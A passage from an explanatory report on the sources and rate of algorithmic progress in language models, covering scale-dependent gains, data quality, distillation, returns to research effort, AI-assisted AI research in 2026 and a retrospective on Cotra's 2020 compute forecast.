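Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same. The two scale-dependent changes get 88% of the credit, including 72% for the transformer alone.

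Small developers gained far less. For a model trained with 10^16 operations, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years.

### How far can small experiments reach?

The weak point is the extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, as Epoch AI points out, but the total applies to models trained with about 10^22, five orders of magnitude more. The curves fit the small models very well, but that can't show that the slopes stay the same at larger scales.

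Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed to their measurements at 10^16 operations. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, so its rough agreement with the 22,000-fold estimate is weak evidence that the accounting is complete. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain throughout that range, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total.

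The LSTM's slope could also be too shallow because of poor tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap, but nobody has much reason to look for them.

A reader of Steve Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raised a different objection. The dataset behind the 8-month estimate contains many transformers from different years, trained with different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, a statistical fit should show it. This is right in principle, and it means that scale dependence can't explain all progress after 2018. But later models usually also had more compute, so the effects of time and compute are hard to separate in this data. When Ho and colleagues later combined many benchmarks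 into a single measure, they had too little data to test whether gains depend on scale, so they assumed that they don't.

Scale dependence may matter more than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two other studies of mixture of experts. One found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. These estimates differ a lot, but in both studies the gain grew with compute. A 7-fold gain instead of a 2-fold one would raise the total from 3,360-fold to nearly 12,000-fold.

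### Which past advances needed large budgets?

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) examined well-known inventions one at a time. They estimated most of the gains using the papers that introduced the inventions, then judged whether each invention's main benefits appear only with large amounts of compute.

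| Advance | Estimated training gain | Needs large compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20 to 50 | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | 7 to 11 | Yes |
| Sparse attention, which skips many comparisons between pieces of text | 4.8 to 7 | Yes |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 1, but faster text generation | Yes |
| Rotary encoding | 1.7 | No |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67 | No |
| FlashAttention, which uses a chip's memory better | 1, but 2 to 4 times faster | No |

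Josephson (2025), one of the team, says in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that advances of the first kind account for perhaps 99% of the total gain, but the share depends on how one counts. On the logarithmic scale that Gundlach and colleagues use, the estimates in the table would give 86% to 89%, close to their 88%. Both shares depend heavily on the transformer, so they don't independently confirm a general rule.

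The XLab team also trained small GPT-2-style models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention and sparse attention made training the smaller model less efficient, with gain factors of 0.67 and 0.52. In the larger model they were nearly neutral, at 0.93 and 0.96, as one would expect if these techniques need larger models to be useful.

But layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention are supposed to help at every scale, and their combined gain fell from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one. With only two model sizes, one about twice the other, it's hard to tell a trend from the effects of tuning. The results for the larger model also have a problem. The lowest losses reported for multi-query and sparse attention are below the baseline's, which by the study's definition should mean gains of at least 1.

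An idea that helps only at large scale may still take little compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind the experiments in the original papers. About half took no more compute than training GPT-2. The transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations in all, a tiny amount by current standards. These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and Barnett gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer.

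### The case for better data

None of these experiments varied the training data. Beren Millidge thinks, from his experience in the field, that most of the progress came from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he compares Alibaba's Qwen3 models with Meta's older Llama 2. Their designs are almost identical, but Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba added huge amounts of synthetic data (text written by AI models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

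He also points to what companies pay for data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire people to write and label examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers as far as he could tell. Companies would probably not spend that much on data if it didn't work.

Spending on data shows that data is valuable, but not how much compute it saves. Another weakness of the Qwen3 comparison is that Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and training on more text takes more compute. Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed a test that would train old and new designs, each on both old and new data, with the same compute.

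In 2026, Patel and Han ran a version of this test in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public training recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an openly documented model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They scored each model by its average on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

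At 10^19 operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent, because adding them together explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the compute savings seem to overlap. Changing both at once reduced the compute needed 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, while multiplying the separate gains would predict 44-fold.

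Better data probably matters less for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose the text carefully. A large model can learn from much more text, including lower-quality text, and strict filtering may leave too little to train on. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but eventually did more harm than good as compute grew. The experiment also captures little of the benefit of changes that stop large training runs from failing. Patel and Han think these changes were the most valuable part of recent work on model design.

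Which data is better also depends on the test. In the experiment, models trained on The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than those trained on the older Reddit-linked pages. Little of The Pile's material helps with general multiple-choice questions, but it might well have helped on a programming test.

The choice of data still matters at a scale thousands of times larger than Patel and Han's. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites three runs in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, using about 5 × 10^22 operations per run. Depending on the dataset, the average score on ten tests was 60.1, 57.0 or 53.2. The difference between the best and the worst was bigger than the gain from the new network layers tested in the paper. These results don't show how much compute the best dataset saved.

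#### Why data can't explain the 8-month figure

Readers in a LessWrong discussion of Millidge's essay, *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*, pointed out that training on thousands of mathematics problems does little to help a model predict the encyclopedia and newspaper text used to estimate the 8-month halving time. The person who posted the essay had cited Gundlach and colleagues as support. One of that study's co-authors replied that it does not claim that data fills the remaining gap, or that data explains why models have become more capable in general.

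So Millidge and Gundlach could both be right. Scale-dependent algorithms may explain most of the measured progress in predicting text, while data may explain more of the progress on benchmarks, where developers can collect examples of exactly the skills being tested. Data may still not be enough to explain the fastest rates. Epoch AI notes that some estimates remain very high even when researchers try to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on another model's outputs.

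### How distillation flatters the rate

Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, makes these rates look faster when the compute figures leave out the larger model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, training it took about 3% as much compute as training BERT.

DistilBERT performs nearly as well as BERT but couldn't have been trained without it, so the compute saved depends on whether BERT's training is counted. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, training DistilBERT took 3, a 33-fold saving. Together they took 103 units, so a developer who wanted only one model would have saved nothing. If ten small models learned from BERT, each one's share of the total would be 13 units, about an 8-fold saving. Synthetic data raises the same problem, since the figures usually leave out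 the compute used to generate it.

Distillation inflates the measured rate of progress only if it becomes more common or more effective. If the old and new models had equally helpful teachers, the effect cancels out. But suppose the older model learned without a teacher, and a distilled model matched it two years later with 1/33 of the compute. That would look like progress of 5.7-fold a year, even if nobody had improved the learning algorithm.

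One of Byrnes's readers argued that distillation can provide only a one-time gain. Once every developer has adopted it, small models should improve no faster than the large ones that teach them. Byrnes answered that a better teacher allows a smaller student to reach the same score, so the compute needed for that score keeps falling as long as the best models improve. He seems to be right about catch-up progress. This means that fast catch-up can result from progress at the frontier rather than from separate inventions.

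Distillation may also contribute to the gains in frontier models. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5, a much larger model.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues can't isolate this effect. They found that small models came to match an older score with far less compute, which they attribute about equally to methods shared across the field and methods particular to one developer. Either kind of method could include better data or better teacher models.

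### Byrnes's breakdown

In his February 2026 essay, Byrnes divides progress into five kinds. He has never trained a language model, and he wrote the essay partly to invite corrections.

- **The core learning algorithm.** The transformer made a huge difference. Since 2018, other changes to network designs and optimisers have probably added less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year.
- **Handling long texts.** He considers this very important but doesn't know how to put a number on it.
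- **Fitting software to hardware.** These gains have a ceiling, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.
- **Data.** This includes text from paid experts and distillation.
- **New kinds of training and use.** He thinks that changes such as reasoning training don't translate into a gain in efficiency.

As a check, he used Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing instead of about $43,000. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software and 8-fold from data. He chose these guesses so that they multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. Together, the algorithm and data factors imply that training takes 40 times fewer operations. That is about twice the estimate from the nanochat example run, but the difference is within the uncertainty about how long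 OpenAI trained GPT-2.

Byrnes also warns about counting the same improvement twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. It buys more chips, which have trouble exchanging data, and the figure drops to 40%. Engineers then get it back to 60%. Calling this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would be double counting if one has already counted the new chips as extra compute. He suspects that Amodei's guess of fourfold a year includes some double counting of this kind.

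In reply to Byrnes's essay, one reader collected figures for large training runs from 2019 to 2025 and found that chips ran at 30% to 55% of their maximum speed throughout. This finding supports the idea that much software work only prevents bigger clusters from becoming less efficient, and Byrnes used it when he revised the essay. The same reader listed many techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, such as Muon and DeepSeek's ways of saving memory. Gundlach replied that these came after 2023, when his study ends.

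Another reader objected to the fifth category, arguing that if reasoning training lets a small model match a larger one, its gain can be measured in the usual way. This objection is convincing, since Ho and Berg measured such a gain, roughly tenfold on science and mathematics tests. The reader added that reasoning training needs both a method and a supply of suitable tasks, and that neither is much use without the other. If so, there is no correct way to divide the credit between algorithms and data.

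### What if training compute stops growing?

If most gains depend on scale, measured algorithmic progress would slow as soon as training runs stopped growing. In the invented example, the gain would stay at 100 if budgets froze in year four. Developers would still have improvements that work at any scale, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these produced only a 2.6-fold gain between the transformer's invention in 2017 and 2023, or about 17% a year. That rate is probably too low as a forecast, because it leaves out better data, post-training and anything they didn't test.

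Forethought used the first version's figures to estimate that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, instead of every 7, if training runs had been held at 10^18 operations from 2017 to 2025. Almost all of the gain in that estimate comes from the switch to the transformer, so without another invention as important, the doubling time would be far longer.

Commenters on *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* drew different but compatible lessons from this. One thought it made very fast progress from software alone unlikely. Another replied that if two changes accounted for nearly all the progress, nobody can know what a third would do. If both are right, one would expect progress with fixed compute to be slow for long periods, with an occasional large jump.

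Limits on compute could also make the next large improvement harder to find, because an idea that works at scale may look useless in a small test. Barnett nevertheless concludes that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, since so many past innovations came from experiments that used little compute. But among the experiments that did need a significant amount, the compute used has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical experiment in this group will use around 10^24 operations by 2028, so a fixed cap would matter more over time.

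If better data explains the gains, progress should slow more gently, because companies could go on paying experts, building training tasks and generating text without making their training runs larger. But some of these sources will run out. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and a selection can only get so much better. They didn't test whether synthetic data can replace what runs out. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow a period of accelerating AI progress but not stop it.

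Distillation would let small models keep catching up for a while, but without better teacher models, that progress would taper off as the small models approached the best existing ones.

In early 2026, Epoch AI observed that models had improved over the previous year even though training compute had grown little, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. A complete stop in compute growth would be a stronger test, but the result might take years to appear. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicts that AI progress will slow perhaps two to three years after compute growth does.

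## Does more research effort, human or AI, raise the rate?

More research effort probably does speed up algorithmic progress, but the effect of a one-off increase fades as ideas get harder to find. Keeping the rate steady requires a workforce that keeps growing, as it has at AI companies. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. Companies can't hire people at that pace for long, but they could add AI researchers much faster.

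### Returns to research effort

Economists often describe this process with an equation from Charles Jones's work on economic growth. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and the left-hand side is the growth rate of A. E is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find as A rises. λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one moment, and it is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

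The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are roughly the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. If the workforce doubles every 18 months and r is 2, efficiency doubles every nine months. If the workforce stops growing, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, whatever the value of r.

Whether r is above 1 becomes crucial if AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, because effort then grows at the same rate as efficiency. In an example from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, but the next doubling takes more papers. Progress slows if the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, and speeds up if it rises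 by only half.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, r = 0.63 | Months | Papers needed, r = 1.71 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The returns are 1/log2(3), or about 0.63, in the slower case and 1/log2(1.5), or about 1.71, in the faster one. In the faster case, the doublings speed up so much that efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

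Progress could still be fast for a while if the returns to research effort, r, are below 1. If r is 0.7 and efficiency first doubles in one month, each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, and efficiency improves about 30-fold in under a year.

### Do long-studied fields have lower returns?

There is no clear sign that more research effort, human or AI, raises the rate of improvement. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated the returns to research effort for five kinds of software, and Ho and Whitfill later added language models.

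| Field | Measure of effort | Returns | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | Tests run per day | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90%) |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning, samples needed | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90%) |
| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |
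| SAT solvers | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90%) |

Chess and SAT solving are both old fields, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. Linear programming progressed slowly, as one might expect of an old field. Its algorithms took over six years to double in efficiency, compared with nine months in computer vision. But the estimates imply that its number of authors also grew far more slowly, doubling about every nine and a half years, compared with every 13 months in computer vision. The difference in progress between old and new fields may therefore depend on how quickly new people join them.

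The SAT figure is shaky because Erdil and colleagues had no direct measurement of the rate. They assumed that solvers doubled in efficiency every two years, because a study had found that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. Grace's slower estimate of about 10% a year, though it covers a shorter period, would lower the returns to roughly 1.

For every field except chess, the estimate is based on a single average rate of progress. It also depends on who counts as working in the field. Language models use residual connections, a way of linking a network's layers that came from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the research behind these models. Ho and Whitfill's own estimate for computer vision is 1.26, a little lower than the one in the table.

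#### The chess data

Stockfish has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024. Its developers know how many rating points a faster computer adds, so Erdil and colleagues could convert each gain in strength into an equivalent gain in speed. They estimated λ at 0.39, which means that doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31% at first (2^0.39). Their estimate of β was 0.48, so each doubling of efficiency would slow progress by about 28%.

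Dividing the 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% annual growth in testing would have given returns of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. Most estimates for AI companies use this kind of division because the available data aren't good enough for a better method.

Effort here means the number of automated tests, which take computer time. The chess result is therefore closer to an estimate of the returns to experiments than of the returns to people's ideas.

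#### Does effort cause the progress?

The evidence that more effort causes faster progress is weak. In the chess data, the link between effort and progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but people may put more effort into a field because it already looks promising. For the whole US economy, where estimates of r are only 0.25 to 0.32, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. The problem is probably that the usual measures of effort are poor, since few people believe that research is useless.

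### What AI contributed in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led, under human supervision, 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it.

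The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, and the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. A share of working time is also different from a share of progress, since some tasks take many hours but matter little.

METR studied the effect on progress from inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Globaia, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October. Most of that came from AI helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

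Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview that The News International reported in late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The October report is better evidence because it gives measurements, though Kavukcuoglu may have been referring to later work.

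An earlier acceleration almost certainly had causes other than AI assistance. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, long before AI led much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. So a new method can raise the rate as much as AI assistance appears to have done at Anthropic.

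#### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. By the third quarter, each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to a securities filing covered by Infobae. If METR is right, progress became about twice as fast over a similar period.

One reason for the gap is that programming is only part of research. If a researcher spends 40% of the time programming and AI makes that part ten times as fast, the whole job still takes 64% as long, so the researcher works only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant programming would raise that only to about 1.7 times, because the researcher still has to choose what to try, wait for experiments and work out what the results mean.

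Much of the extra code may also be worth less than the code people wrote before. When METR (2026) surveyed people about using AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4- to 2-fold. People probably use AI for many jobs they wouldn't have bothered to do by hand. And a better training method may need very little code. The agents in the NanoGPT speedrun could run thousands of experiments, but they mostly recombined known ideas.

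### More kinds of task, or cheaper work?

Tadepalli distinguishes two ways better AI can speed up research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of useful work AI does per unit of computing on those tasks, so doing a task better with the same computing also counts as a gain in efficiency.

He finds that progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with very little compute, but the tasks that only people can do still hold research back. Improving capability alone lets AI do more kinds of task, but the company has to spread the same chips more thinly across them.

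Each condition is a return that must be above 1. For efficiency, the calculation is short:

r_E = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both figures are natural-logarithm rates, equal to about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year. The growth in effort comes from staff numbers at leading AI companies.

For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's finding that the time horizon doubled every 131 days after 2023, and credits 46% of that growth to software. He uses the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how much research work a longer horizon covers. By his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives a capability return of 3.45, well above 1. That figure may be too optimistic because METR's tasks are tidier than much real research.

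He then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because he chose the inputs to cover the published range. He has more confidence in his finding that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the obstacle. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

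#### Why the rate of efficiency progress matters most

Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with only 24% for knowing the other five inputs. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress met both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

The rate matters so much because the central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold and the published estimates differ about tenfold. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the estimate from *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running models falls 3.2-fold each year. He splits the other half equally among three estimates for training: the 8.4-month halving for text prediction, the nine-month halving for ImageNet, and the 2.6-fold gain over 11 years that Gundlach and colleagues found for improvements that help at every scale.

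That last estimate is only about 9% a year. Dropping it and dividing its weight between the other two training estimates raises the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.24. So the result depends partly on whether gains that need ever larger training runs should count when the number of chips is fixed.

The data also cover different periods, since most of the staff figures start in late 2022 but the prices run only from April 2024 to November 2025. If AI becomes much better than people at choosing research directions, the model counts the resulting acceleration only as a gain in efficiency. The model also leaves out the computing that experiments need.

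### Do experiments need more chips?

AI researchers could produce far more ideas than a company has the chips to test. If testing is the main limit, adding more AI researchers would do little to speed up progress.

Forethought's best guess for the returns to AI software research is 1 to 4, which is higher than most of the estimates by field because it includes gains from post-training and new capabilities. It lowers the guess to 0.5 to 2 if the number of chips is fixed, since researchers may have found many past improvements only because growing budgets let them work at new scales.

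It doesn't cut the guess further because there are several ways around the limit:

- More efficient training makes each experiment cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- Small experiments can predict large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.
- AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before a run and stop it once the answer is clear.
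- Some improvements, such as better prompts or better software around a model, need little compute to test.

Ho and Whitfill are less optimistic. They consider a formula in which research output depends on both experimental compute (K) and labour (L):

research output = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

The exponents come from a guess that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. If compute (K) stays fixed, only labour can grow, which cuts the estimated returns to a third of their value, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models.

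They also measured effort by OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers instead of by papers. With training efficiency improving about threefold a year, the returns are about 0.96 before the cut and 0.32 after it. The figure after the cut would reach 1 only if efficiency had improved roughly 30-fold a year, which is above Ho's later best guess of 10-fold but within his range of 2 to 50.

Under this formula, enough extra labour can still make up for a lack of compute. Other formulas put a ceiling on how much labour can help. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses one in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. A compute limit could therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow a very large speed-up.

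The same disagreement affects estimates of AI's current contribution. Anthropic estimated that the uplift in staff productivity would have to be about ten times what it had observed to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as about a 40-fold speed-up of labour, which it considers far too high, and guesses about 5-fold instead. Ho and Whitfill's formula gives 8-fold for doubling research output, since the cube root of 8 is 2.

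Direct estimates of how well labour can replace compute are inconclusive. Tadepalli cites a study in which Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on what they counted as compute. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that companies can readily use more labour in place of compute. It was about zero when they counted the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, so extra labour would be almost useless without more chips. Researchers can save compute by running smaller experiments, but this helps only if the results hold in large models. Much past progress came from gains that depend on scale, which is a reason to doubt that they always will.

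## What rate should a forecaster assume?

For the best AI models, a reasonable central assumption is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, as long as training budgets keep growing. The compute needed to catch up with an existing model falls faster, perhaps by a factor of 20 a year. Nobody has measured a rate for abilities that are hard to score.

The assumed rate can move a forecast by many years. The best-documented case is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which got several difficult inputs roughly right but assumed that algorithms would improve only about 1.3-fold a year.

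### Cotra's 2020 forecast

Cotra asked when a developer would be able to afford to train a transformative model, meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute this would take with the algorithms of 2020, mostly by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. She then projected spending on the largest training run, the price of compute, and the efficiency of algorithms. Her forecast date is when the growing amount of compute a developer can buy reaches the amount needed, which falls as algorithms improve.

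For algorithms, Cotra started from the ImageNet rate and a second-hand summary of Grace's six fields, which put halving times at 13 to 36 months. She then slowed the rate because she doubted that benchmark gains would fully carry over. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she ended up with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, or a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year, depending on the biological comparison. Her median date was 2050, and her model gave about an 8% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2030.

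Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten compares these inputs with Epoch AI's later figures. Cotra assumed that algorithms improve about 1.3-fold a year, as did Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023. Epoch AI's figure was 3-fold a year. Over six years, the lower rate gives a gain of about 5-fold (1.3^6) and the higher rate about 700-fold (3^6).

The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about 150 after six years. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and at that pace it would take another four years to make up the difference. The error also keeps compounding until the forecast date. Alexander estimates the gap between 2020 models and the requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. The table shows when steady growth from mid-2020 would close that gap.

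| Inputs | Training compute, growth per year | Algorithms, gain per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson had them | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2042 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 2032 |

Correcting the assumption about algorithms moves the date by more than eight years, and correcting the one about compute moves it by only about one more year. This calculation is simpler than Cotra's model, in which growth in spending and improvements in price each slow to about 1.3-fold a year after 2025. This is partly why her date was later than 2042.

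Alexander also reports a recalculation by John Crox, who put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model and moved the date for AI that can do essentially all cognitive work from 2043 to 2030. (Other accounts give Davidson's original date as 2040.) The growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute required for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, after estimating how much AI research the models of 2024 could already do.

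The weak input may have been hard to spot in advance, because the important disagreements at the time seemed to be about hardware. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, about 30 superforecasters, people with excellent records in such contests, predicted a halving time of 1.6 years on ImageNet, which was faster than Cotra's assumption. Yet when Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model, the median date moved later, to about 2090, because they expected much slower growth in spending and slower falls in the price of compute. Lengthening their halving time for algorithms made little difference to the result.

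Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also criticised her for using single values for such inputs instead of distributions that change over time, which was probably the more useful criticism. A forecaster who isn't sure whether the rate is 1.3 or 3 should give early dates a substantial probability, and using only 1.3 hides that probability.

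### What the miss shows

Most of the error came from the rate Cotra started with rather than from her decision to slow it. Her starting rate, a halving time of 16 months, means a 1.68-fold improvement a year, or about 22-fold over six years. Slowing it to 1.3-fold a year accounts for a factor of 4.7 in the error. The remaining factor of 32 comes from the difference between the original ImageNet rate and Epoch AI's figure.

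Alexander attributes the low ImageNet rate to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target, whereas pushing the frontier is hard and leaves more room for improvement. This may be part of the reason, but Hernandez and Brown found almost the same rate at a harder level of accuracy, and Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated a halving about every nine months for ImageNet, or a factor of 2.5 a year. If Cotra had used that estimate without adjustment, she would have been close to 3. Her reliance on a single measurement was therefore a bigger problem than her use of ImageNet.

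The miss is much weaker evidence against her reason for slowing the rate, because the higher estimates also come from benchmarks and nobody has yet trained the transformative model she was forecasting.

The best evidence against her comes from outcomes outside benchmarks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that the leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the estimated speed-up in coding from AI rose from 1.25-fold to 4-fold in seven months. Customers and engineers seem to be getting real value from models whose scores have risen.

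However, neither figure measures training compute. Revenue also rises when companies devote more chips to serving customers, and employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The work behind both figures includes a lot of programming, which is unusually easy to check.

But there are good reasons to expect AI to do best where benchmarks exist. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, lists features that make a task easier for AI than for people, including plentiful training data, answers that are easier to check than to produce, quick feedback, and mistakes that do little harm. Good benchmarks have many of these features. Greenblatt's estimate that models can handle easily checked software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's standard ones also supports this expectation.

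But a task can be harder for AI even if AI improves at it just as quickly. Davidson's model accounts for this by assuming that harder tasks require more effective compute, without changing the rate of improvement. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. Effective compute would grow that much in about four years at the 10.7-fold yearly growth in Alexander's comparison, or in about seven at the 3.6-fold growth that Cotra and Davidson expected.

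Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* instead adjusts the rate to account for Cotra's worry. It starts from Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image classifiers of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (80% interval 0.244 to 0.775), or 2.5-fold a year (1.8 to 6). It then multiplies the figure in orders of magnitude by a "domain transfer multiplier", which represents how much faster or slower progress towards a transformative model might be. A multiplier of 0.5 would turn 2.5-fold a year into 1.6-fold. Epoch AI based its range of multipliers on an internal poll rather than on measurements.

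Cotra's adjustment roughly doubled the halving time, from 16 months to 32, which is equivalent to a multiplier of about 0.5. A forecaster who still finds her reasoning convincing could apply the same multiplier to a better starting rate, which would turn 3-fold a year into 1.7-fold. For abilities that are hard to score, a multiplier of 0.5 would be a defensible guess, but so would a multiplier of 1.

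### Forecasts that tie the rate to compute

Newer forecasts rarely assume that algorithms will improve at a fixed rate. Davidson's model already made progress depend on research spending, which he expected to grow faster as AI became more valuable. GATE, an economic model of AI automation, works similarly.

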